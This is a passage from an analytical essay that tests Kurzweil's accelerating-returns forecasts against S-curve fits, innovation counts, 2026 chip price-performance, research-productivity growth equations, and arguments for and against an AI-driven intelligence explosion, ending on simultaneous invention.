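The S-curve fitted somewhat better, with a chi-square (a measure of misfit) of 20.2 against 28.3. This is thin support, because both fits are statistically acceptable and the curves separate clearly only at the last few milestones. Modis had only one date for each milestone of the past hundred years, so he could not estimate the error from a spread of dates and used the average error instead. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise treats the series as readable either as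 half an S-curve or as the approach to a singularity.

The two curves made different forecasts. After the last milestone, in 1995, the exponential predicts gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years, which put the next milestones in about 2008, 2015 and 2018. Together with all the later gaps, these total about 25 years, so the curve reaches infinity around 2020. The S-curve predicts a gap of 38 years, which puts the next milestone in about 2033. Modis (2020) revisited the forecasts in an update of the same title and found no milestone in any of the three years the exponential predicted.

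However, Modis judged his own forecasts, and someone else might have counted the smartphone as a milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) used a new list of 14 milestones since people tamed fire. He named AI as the latest, comparable in importance to the internet, and expected the next around 2050 to 2052. Even with the new list, if AI qualified as a milestone by 2025, it came at least eight years before the S-curve's date and well after the exponential's.

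His more general argument is that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the standard formula

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the curve is practically exponential. Once it has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the difference is 15 per cent, which Modis considers enough to tell them apart. Below that level, a forecaster with noisy data cannot know whether the ceiling is ten times today's level or ten million times.

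Modis's forecasts of ceilings did no better. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold from 2012, when Intel's Poulson chip had 3.1 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip, had 57 billion in 2021, about 18 times as many. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population within ten years, though he allowed for later growth in poorer countries. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online. Kurzweil accepts that each method has a ceiling but expects the next method to take over. Modis answers that a cascade of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. He may be right, but nobody can tell from the lower part of a curve how high it will go.

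### Counting innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre in California, counted events per person instead of measuring the gaps between them. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the fifteenth century from a published chronology of science and technology and divided the yearly number by the world's population. His fitted bell-shaped curve, adjusted for population growth, peaks in 1873 at about 16 events a year per billion people. Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, reported that the rate had fallen to about seven by 2005, the same as in 1600. Huebner estimated that people had already developed 85 per cent of the technologies that would ever be worth their cost.

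Huebner's rate of events per person fell after its 1873 peak, but the total number of events per year rose because the population grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.5 billion in 2005. His rates work out to roughly 22 events a year in 1873 and 45 in 2005. This doubling took about 130 years, which is much slower than the doubling every decade that Kurzweil claims for the rate of progress.

Kurzweil told Adler that the list was arbitrary and that arbitrary measures give meaningless results. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies more strongly to Kurzweil's own milestone lists, some of which have only 16 or 20 entries. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, and noted that only some had grown exponentially.

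John Smart, who headed the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted Huebner's finding but explained it differently. He argued that innovation had moved "under the hood", with computers doing so much of the design and production of a modern car that people no longer noticed the individual improvements. Huebner replied that if the chroniclers of technology don't notice an event, it is probably minor. But thousands of small improvements can add up to a large one, as they did in computing. Smart's explanation also creates a problem for Kurzweil, because if historians cannot see the innovations that matter, their lists can't support his case either.

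Huebner's second measure was patents granted to US residents per head of population, which peaked in 1916. According to Reason (2005), the rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75 per cent of the peak by 1999. In his review in the online discussion *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), Smart used newer figures and found it back at 95 per cent. By 2019 US residents were receiving about 500 patents a year per million people, well above the old peak of under 400. The decline Huebner saw has therefore reversed, though changes in law and business practice can raise the number of patents without any increase in invention.

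A much larger count contradicts him on the world as a whole. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to identify 54,079 technological innovations in the English Wikipedia and record when and where each first worked. They found that innovations per head have risen enormously over the very long run. The rate has risen steadily in the United States over two centuries, but it has stagnated in Britain since the country's early industrial lead and declined in Germany and France after the Second World War. Their count stops at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet fully cover later inventions.

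It is difficult to choose between the two counts. A printed chronology has limited space, and its authors may divide the pages among periods. Wikipedia has no such limit, but its volunteers probably know more about software than about medieval mills. Buera and colleagues checked their count against patents and found good agreement across countries, but only for 1970 to 1999. They also found that one or two countries, with less than a tenth of the world's people, produced half of all innovations over the past three centuries. A global total can therefore look smooth even when it depends heavily on very few places.

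### Did the grandmother see more?

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2008) doubts that life has been changing faster. Born in 1956, he compares himself with his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. He had seen the information age, the contraceptive pill, and men on the moon "with little to come of it". Modis, by contrast, thinks Nordmann's generation will have seen more change than any before or after it.

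Nordmann's case is persuasive about daily life, but it doesn't refute exponential progress in technology. If 200 children in every thousand die and medicine cuts that number by 80 per cent, it saves 160. A second cut of 80 per cent, which may be just as hard to achieve, saves only 32 more. Improvement at a constant percentage rate therefore brings smaller and smaller benefits once the worst problems are gone. Nordmann's case does undermine Kurzweil's claim that people will experience thousands of years of progress in this century, if "progress" means changes that matter to them.

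Nordmann also mocked forecasts that links between brains and computers would be as fast as speech by 2020. The rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, but he thought it could not rise much further because sending each bit took intense concentration. In 2023, two research teams in California decoded the attempted speech of paralysed patients at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The forecasts were too optimistic, but they were closer than Nordmann expected because the researchers had found a method that did not require such concentration.

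### A good fit that failed

Von Foerster's population equation is a useful warning about all such curves, because its date has now passed. With population N in people and t in years, his fit was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error in von Foerster's population formula was about 7 per cent, and the predicted date of doomsday seemed to settle as data accumulated. He calculated that, using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) explained that he did not literally believe the population would become infinite, and that his real aim was to start an argument about birth control.

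| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Population totals stayed above the equation's values until the early 1990s. Umpleby reported in *Science* in 1987 that population was "still ahead of schedule". The departure from the equation is visible only from around 2000 on a graph in *End of the world in 2026?*.

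But the growth rate had started falling much earlier. The equation requires annual growth of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, so the rate must keep rising, from 1.6 per cent in 1963 to 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in 1963, according to the census figures Huebner cites, and fell below the equation's rate in the mid-1970s. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also places the end of hyperbolic growth in the mid-1960s. A population already above the equation's prediction can stay above it for decades after growth begins to slow, so the total did not show the break until thirty years later.

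Von Foerster reasoned that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population supports itself better and grows faster. Alexander (2019) explains in *1960* that more people also meant more inventions, which in turn supported more people. The equation failed because this feedback loop broke when couples chose to have fewer children, which no one could have predicted from historical population data.

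Kurzweil's curves could fail in the same way. A better test of whether they still hold is to check whether the growth rate is rising, as his law requires, as well as whether computers keep getting cheaper.

### How well technology forecasts do

The Alignment Forum's *Technological forecasting* calls Béla Nagy's database of technology costs perhaps the most systematic attempt to extrapolate from past data. Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2013) used it in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* to compare several forecasting rules on 62 technologies. For each past date, they made forecasts from the data available by then and compared them with what happened. The best rule was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Moore's law, in its general form of an exponential fall in cost over time, did nearly as well. The two are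 hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially.

Some evidence also supports Kurzweil's claim that computing grows faster than exponentially. *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six long data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information. It rejected constant exponential growth in all six and found the data consistent with shrinking doubling times. These series are better evidence than the milestone chart because each measures something definite, but they cover only information technology and end before the most recent chips.

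Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong an exponential forecast is likely to be. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random surprise. Let K be the typical size of a surprise, m the number of years of past data and τ the number of years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

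K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future surprises, and the second from not knowing the true trend. Suppose the surprises are about 20 per cent a year and the forecaster has 50 years of data. A forecast 25 years ahead then has a standard error of 1.2 in the logarithm, or a factor of about 3.4 either way. If the surprises are 40 per cent a year, the factor is about 12. Farmer and Lafond found that a refined version of this formula described the forecast errors well across 53 technologies.

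In their model, each surprise shifts a technology's cost in all later years, and the cost has no tendency to return to its old path. A lucky breakthrough, or the lack of one because an inventor is missing, can therefore change the cost permanently, although the technology can still be forecast fairly well.

### The computing forecast in 2026

Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2026. Checking this figure requires deciding what counts as a calculation, because AI chips run faster when they store each number in fewer binary digits, or bits, and so less precisely. Kurzweil said his figures from 2000 onward assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought at least a hundred times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. AI chips specialise in such calculations, so it is fair to compare his forecast with their speed at low precision,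 but not to add a further factor of a hundred in his favour.

Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, began shipping in late 2024. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and the table uses $35,000. The RTX 5090 is a gaming graphics card with a list price of $1,999, though shops have often charged more. The speeds are Nvidia's maximum ratings, and real programs run slower.

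| Chip and precision | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from the 2026 forecast | Year the formula reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 16-bit | 6.4 × 10^13 | 1,700-fold | 2016 |
| B200, 4-bit | 2.6 × 10^14 | 430-fold | 2018 |
| RTX 5090, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^14 | 1,100-fold | 2017 |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit | 8.4 × 10^14 | 130-fold | 2020 |

Kurzweil counted in constant dollars, so adjusting for inflation since 2001 cuts each shortfall by nearly half. Nvidia rates its next generation of data-centre chips, Rubin, at more than five times the B200's 4-bit speed. If a Rubin chip cost the same as a B200, the shortfall would still be about 80-fold before adjusting for inflation. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, and $1,000 should have bought that much computing around 2023. In early 2025 it cost about $24,000 in graphics cards at 4-bit precision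 and nearly $200,000 at 16-bit.

Computing has kept growing exponentially, but the growth rate has stopped rising. Kurzweil's formula predicts a 20-million-fold improvement in price-performance from 2000 to 2025. Compared with the formula's value for 2000, the 2025 graphics card is about 40,000 times better at 16-bit precision and about 330,000 times better at 4-bit, doubling every 1.6 or 1.4 years. This error is well outside the range that Farmer and Lafond's formula would suggest for an ordinary exponential forecast. On Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time should have fallen from 1.2 years in 2000 to less than 11 months by now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2023 that the price-performance of AI chips was doubling only about every two years.

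Kurzweil expected smaller transistors to bring two gains. Twice as many would fit on a chip, and the circuits would run twice as fast because electrons had less far to travel. The speed gains largely ended around 2005, when faster circuits became too hot. Engineers then put more processors on each chip and ran them in parallel.

Kurzweil's candidates for the next paradigm were carbon nanotube circuits, three-dimensional silicon chips, and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing. None of them has replaced the flat silicon chip as the main computing technology. He was partly right about three-dimensional chips, since manufacturers now stack memory in layers and place it beside the processor. The larger change was a move to graphics processors and other chips designed for neural networks, all made of silicon transistors. He had pointed out that the brain gets its power from doing many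 slow calculations in parallel, which is close to how these chips work. But he expected a new material or a new kind of physics to keep up the pace of improvement after 2019, and the industry has instead continued with silicon at a slower pace.

### The dates for machine intelligence

His forecasts for supercomputers were much more accurate than those for $1,000 machines. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain's calculating speed by 2010, and the American machine Sequoia had a peak speed of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in 2012. When computing cost more than he expected, governments could make up for it by spending more.

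Kurzweil also expected computers to read on their own and understand what they read by the second decade of the century. Language models that could discuss an unfamiliar document reliably enough for ordinary use came in the early 2020s, a few years late. His brain-scanning forecasts look much worse. He thought that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through the brain's capillaries and record its details, and nobody is close to building them. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with the 100 billion Kurzweil counts in a human brain.

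His most important forecast, that AI will be able to do everything a human being can by 2029, can't be judged yet. By December 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still made mistakes that a careful colleague would not, and robots could not do most manual work. AI may not be able to do literally everything a human can by 2029. Still, the forecast looks far more accurate than most people would have guessed when he published it, and anyone who dismissed it because they thought technology was slowing down has been less accurate than he has.

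Kurzweil's 2029 date has held up better than the price forecast he based it on. The leading AI companies bought tens of thousands of chips and trained their models on machines costing billions of dollars, rather than waiting for $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing. If an AI meets the 2029 date, it will be partly because of spending decisions and advances in software, which a chart of computing per $1,000 doesn't measure.

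## Whether progress can keep feeding on itself

Kurzweil's law holds only if better tools outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems left after people solve the easy ones. The steady fall in the price of computing since 2000 suggests that the two have roughly balanced each other.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called the growing difficulty a "complexity brake" in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines the argument, the software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045, because neuroscience gets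 harder as it advances. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes a passage in which they wrote that the closer people look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because the genome has to contain it. The compressed human genome is about 50 million bytes, and he assigned half of that to the brain. The brain has trillions of connections, so a design that small must repeat the same patterns many times. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

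The point about the genome is weaker than it sounds, because a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, and an adult brain also contains whatever its owner has learned. Language models illustrate both sides of the dispute, since the program that trains one is short but the trained model has billions of adjustable numbers that nobody fully understands. Engineers built these models anyway, by the third route in the outline. Allen and Greaves may have been right that understanding the brain keeps getting harder, but this did not hold back AI as much as they expected.

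They also wrote that if a singularity did arrive by 2045, it would be because of unforeseeable breakthroughs, not because a law of exponential progress had made it inevitable. That would give individuals a larger role than Kurzweil allows.

### Chollet's queue of researchers

The AI researcher François Chollet applied a similar argument to the whole of science in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He noted that the number of scientists in the world doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He concluded that exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress.

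Chollet supported this with a simulation. A field contains, say, 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact between 0 and 100 and requiring a random amount of effort in the same range. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort, and each picks the remaining discoveries that yield the most impact for that effort. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

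Chollet took this for an exponential decline, but in an exponential decline each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact. Here the second achieves 39 per cent of the first's, and the third 79 per cent of the second's. The running totals of impact are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which are within about 2 per cent of growth with the square root of the number of researchers. If progress follows the square root of total effort, and effort doubles every ten years, then progress doubles every twenty, which is slower but still exponential until the field begins to run out of discoveries. Progress would be linear, as Chollet claims, if each equally important discovery took, for example, twice as much effort as the one before, but his simulation does not produce that pattern.

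He then imagined an AI that uses its own discoveries to speed up its research. Because he again assumed that the value of discoveries falls exponentially, the AI's progress eventually slows towards zero. He allowed that progress might accelerate at first if enough big discoveries remained, and this early period is the one that people who expect an explosion care about.

The simulation is more useful for judging whether a field depends on its founder, a question Chollet did not ask. In this model, the founder has an enormous impact but is completely replaceable. The first researcher has more than twice the impact of the second only because she got there first. Without her, the second researcher would have found the field untouched and achieved 801 points in her place, and the field would have lost only what the last person in the queue contributes.

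### The growth equation

Economists describe the contest between better tools and harder problems with an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects the search for more. It is positive if past discoveries help later research more than they hinder it by leaving fewer easy discoveries to make, and negative if they hinder it more.

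Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1). Suppose the number of researchers never changes and technology starts out growing at 5 per cent a year. If φ is 0.5, the growth rate falls as technology improves, and after 40 years technology is 4 times its original level. If φ is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at 5 per cent, and technology reaches 7.4 times its original level over the same period. If φ is 1.5, the growth rate rises so quickly that technology becomes infinite in year 40.

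A value of φ between 0 and 1 makes Kurzweil and his critics both partly right. With φ at 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology doubles the amount that the same researchers add each year, so past advances do help. But technology is now four times as large, so its percentage growth rate has halved. Keeping up exponential growth then takes more and more researchers. If their number grows at a rate n, technology settles down to growing at

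g = λn/(1 − φ)

If λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year, technology grows by 4 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology's growth rate falls to zero.

Machines could remove this dependence on population. Suppose that they do all the research and that their effort is proportional to the level of technology, so that L = cA. The equation becomes

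dA/dt = k·A^(λ+φ)

where k = δ·c^λ. By Ord's test, growth is hyperbolic if λ + φ exceeds 1. Here is one case on each side of that line, both starting with growth of 10 per cent a year. In the slower case λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.3, and the solution is A = (1 + 0.02t)^5. In the faster case λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.7, and the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.02t)^5.

| Level of technology | Year reached, λ + φ = 0.8 | Year reached, λ + φ = 1.2 |
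|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 4 times | 16.0 | 12.1 |
| 8 times | 25.8 | 17.0 |
| 16 times | 37.1 | 21.3 |
| 32 times | 50 | 25 |
| Infinite | never | 50 |

The two cases look much alike for the first decade. Ideas get harder to find in both, because φ is below 1, but growth explodes in only one. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not enough to show whether automated research would take off, because that depends on how much harder they get. Kurzweil's simplest model, in which knowledge grows in proportion to itself, lies exactly on the boundary, λ + φ = 1, so a slight change in either exponent would eventually make its growth slow down or explode.

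### Eighteen times the researchers

The best-known measurements come from Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

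Sceptics often cite the 18-fold increase, and it does show that Moore's law depended on growing research effort. But the same figures also put chips above the threshold for explosive growth. In those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of output. In the equation this ratio is λ/(1 − φ), which is greater than 1 whenever λ + φ is. If machines could do all the work of chip researchers equally effectively, each doubling of their power would come sooner than the last.

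In the economy as a whole, by contrast, a doubling of research effort has gone with only about a third of a doubling in productivity, according to estimates by Bloom and his co-authors. That is well below the threshold. Economic growth could still speed up, because machines can also produce goods and services, and robots that build more robots would increase output even without new ideas.

### Three feedback loops

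Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill apply the same test to AI in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They distinguish three loops through which AI could speed up its own development.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would sustain acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new leading model | About 50 per cent |
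| Chip technology | The design and quality of chips | Many months to print new chips | About 65 per cent |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through robots that build and run factories | Years to build a factory | About 80 per cent |

The probabilities apply only if AI has fully automated the work in question, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first because that work is entirely virtual. If the software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, the other two loops could still do so, but later and more slowly.

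Their figure for the software loop is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either speed up or slow down. If λ is 1, then with a ratio of 1.2 each doubling of output takes 11 per cent less time than the one before, and with a ratio of 3.6 it takes 39 per cent less. With a ratio of 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and automated research soon becomes very slow.

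Even at 1.2, progress would accelerate gradually at first. If the first doubling took six months, the first six would take a little over two years in total, and the seventh would take three months. By then doublings would be arriving as fast as companies can train new models, so they could speed up much further only if training became faster or if improvements didn't need a new training run.

### Thorstad's objections

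In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence but doubts the claim that it would then improve itself until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. He also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, single bottlenecks hold up whole processes, physical resources run short, and intelligence rises more slowly than computing power.

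Thorstad adds drugs and farming to chips as examples of fields where new ideas have become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by more than 60 per cent from 1971 to 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same decline, because it comes from the problems and not from the researchers. He is right, but the growth equation already includes this decline and still produces an explosion when λ + φ is above 1. To show that growth would slow, he would have to show that λ + φ is below 1 for AI research, and the falling productivity he cites doesn't establish that.

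His argument about physical limits is sound for the long run, but a process can accelerate a great deal before it reaches them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software alone could have the same effect as about 10 trillion times as much computing before it reached its limits, though an estimate so far beyond anyone's experience is little more than a guess.

Thorstad's most persuasive point is about computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research in which exponentially more computing brought only steady gains in chess, Go, protein folding, and predicting weather and oil reserves. However, the chess and Go results depend on the choice of scale. Players' ratings are logarithmic, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected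 to score about ten times as many game points as the opponent. So when a player's rating rises linearly, the expected ratio of game points against a fixed opponent rises exponentially.

Davidson and colleagues accept much the same relation between computing and ability. They estimate that in recent years a jump as large as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 1,000 times more effective computing. At that rate, their factor of 10 trillion would produce only about four such jumps. Four more jumps within a few years would be momentous, but nobody knows whether they would leave people as far behind as Thorstad's opponents expect.

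### What holds research back

Thorstad's bottlenecks matter even if the exponents favour an explosion. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Jones (2026) applies this reasoning to the economy in *AI and Our Economic Future*. He calls the tasks people still have to do "weak links" and expects them to delay the effects of AI. American income per head has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. If AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links, he thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, incomes double every 14 years rather than every 35, which would be a historic change but not an explosion. Jones has since gone to work for the AI company Anthropic.

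In AI research the most disputed bottleneck is computing. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips. Economists often represent this with a formula in which the pace of research, R, depends on both computing, C, and researchers, L:

R = (½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ (rho) is, the less researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose C, L and R all start at 1, and the number of researchers then grows without limit while the supply of chips stays fixed. Research can never go more than twice as fast as at the start if ρ is −1. The limit is 5.7 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, and 32 times if ρ is −0.2.

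In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies to estimate how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other. One version of their model implied that researchers can readily replace computing power. Another, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, implied that they hardly can. People who expect a software explosion reply that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. This works if small experiments reliably predict how large models will behave, but if researchers must test each idea at full size, the experiments grow along with the models and chips remain a constraint.

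OpenAI's figures give some idea of how much research AI can already do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aimed to build an automated researcher by March 2028. In a second report under the same main title, published in November, it estimated that in October its agents had completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The heaviest users among the researchers ran up bills of as much as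 $23,000 a day.

A doubling in seven months is very fast, but 46 per cent is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to AI, not the share of all research that AI does. Even if agents did 46 per cent of all research instantly, research would go only 1.85 times as fast until they took on the rest. OpenAI warned in September that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggested.

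### Signs in the economy

An explosion in computing would change the economy only if computers could take over a growing share of the economy's work. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If computers and software can easily replace other inputs, productivity growth should speed up and an ever larger share of income should go to the owners of capital. He also checked whether spending was shifting towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income had been rising, but at that rate an economic singularity would be about a century away. His data predate the spread of language models, so they show that cheap computers alone had not set off an explosion, but they don't settle whether AI will.

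The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, put a similar question in terms of demand. The elasticity of demand for computing is the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, total spending on computing rises as it gets cheaper, and the fast-improving part of the economy makes up a growing share of the whole. If it is below 1, computing becomes nearly free and stops adding to growth. The economy carries on much as before only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which is why Quiggin calls it a knife-edge. He thought the true figure was a little above 1.

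When the elasticity is close to 1, spending changes slowly. If the elasticity is ε, spending is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − ε. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, so that it falls about a thousandfold in 20 years. Over that time, an elasticity of 1.1 doubles spending and an elasticity of 0.9 halves it, while an elasticity of 1.5 multiplies it by 32. So computing's share of spending could stay fairly stable for a couple of decades and still eventually grow to dominate or shrink to almost nothing.

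Quiggin republished his review of Kurzweil's book, which contains this argument, in October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), after realising that a current debate about AI and growth covered the same ground. When he posted it again in November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he asked whether demand for AI would grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He expected AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents appeared. Otherwise, he thought AI might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, leave others largely unchanged, and lose investors most of their money. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible but thought nobody could be sure.

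However, the elasticity of demand depends on what computers can do. In 2005, no price cut would have led a company to have computers write most of its software, because computers weren't able to do that. Each new ability creates demand that can't be predicted from past sales, so an elasticity that stayed close to 1 for decades is weak evidence about demand for machines that can do research.

### Researchers as interchangeable units

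In the growth equation, L is the amount of research effort, regardless of who supplies it. Suppose that a million people do research, that λ is 1, and that one of them never takes up science. Progress is then a millionth slower for the 40 years that person's career would have lasted, a delay of about 21 minutes. The result is the same whether the missing person is Alan Turing or the least productive member of his department. Because the equation assumes that inventors are replaceable, it isn't evidence that they are.

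Bloom and his co-authors estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so a scientist who earns twice that wage counts as two researchers. This accounts for differences in ability only to the extent that salaries reflect them. Claude Shannon, whose 1948 paper founded information theory, would count as the number of researchers his salary could have hired, even if none of them would have written that paper.

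The philosopher David Chalmers relies on such differences when he argues for an intelligence explosion. He says a relatively small gap in ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important, so a machine slightly better than its designers might design a far better successor. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such systems. If Thorstad is right, Turing was exceptional for something other than general intelligence, and a society could not replace it just by hiring many clever people.

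The equation also represents technology as a single number, A, so progress in one area can always make up for a shortfall in another. It therefore leaves out the delay when a method reaches its limit and nobody has yet found a replacement.

Automated researchers fit the assumption much better than people do, since one copy of a model can replace another exactly. But copies with the same training are likely to try the same ideas and overlook the same ones. Adding more of them would then achieve less than adding the same number of independent researchers, which would lower λ and weaken the feedback loop. People also still have a role that L leaves out. According to OpenAI, its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

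## Simultaneous invention as evidence that inventors are replaceable

The growth equation assumes that one researcher can replace another. The main historical evidence for this comes from multiples, which are discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. In a multiple such as calculus, the time between the first discovery and the second also gives a rough estimate of how much later the discovery would have come without the first discoverer.

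### From a list to a law

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list of multiples in 1922. Kevin Kelly's *Convergence*, a chapter of his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks and found 148 parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. Five men had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently put an electric motor on rails. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

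Ogburn granted that inventors tend to be unusually able. But he thought the supply of ability hardly changes from one century to the next, so it cannot explain why an invention appears when it does. The stock of earlier inventions does change, and in his view it determines what people can invent next. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of the 1922 paper, the paper concludes that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on a single inventor. The summary adds that inventions cannot be known in advance. Ogburn and Thomas therefore agreed with Kurzweil that individuals are replaceable, but not that anyone can forecast what they will invent.

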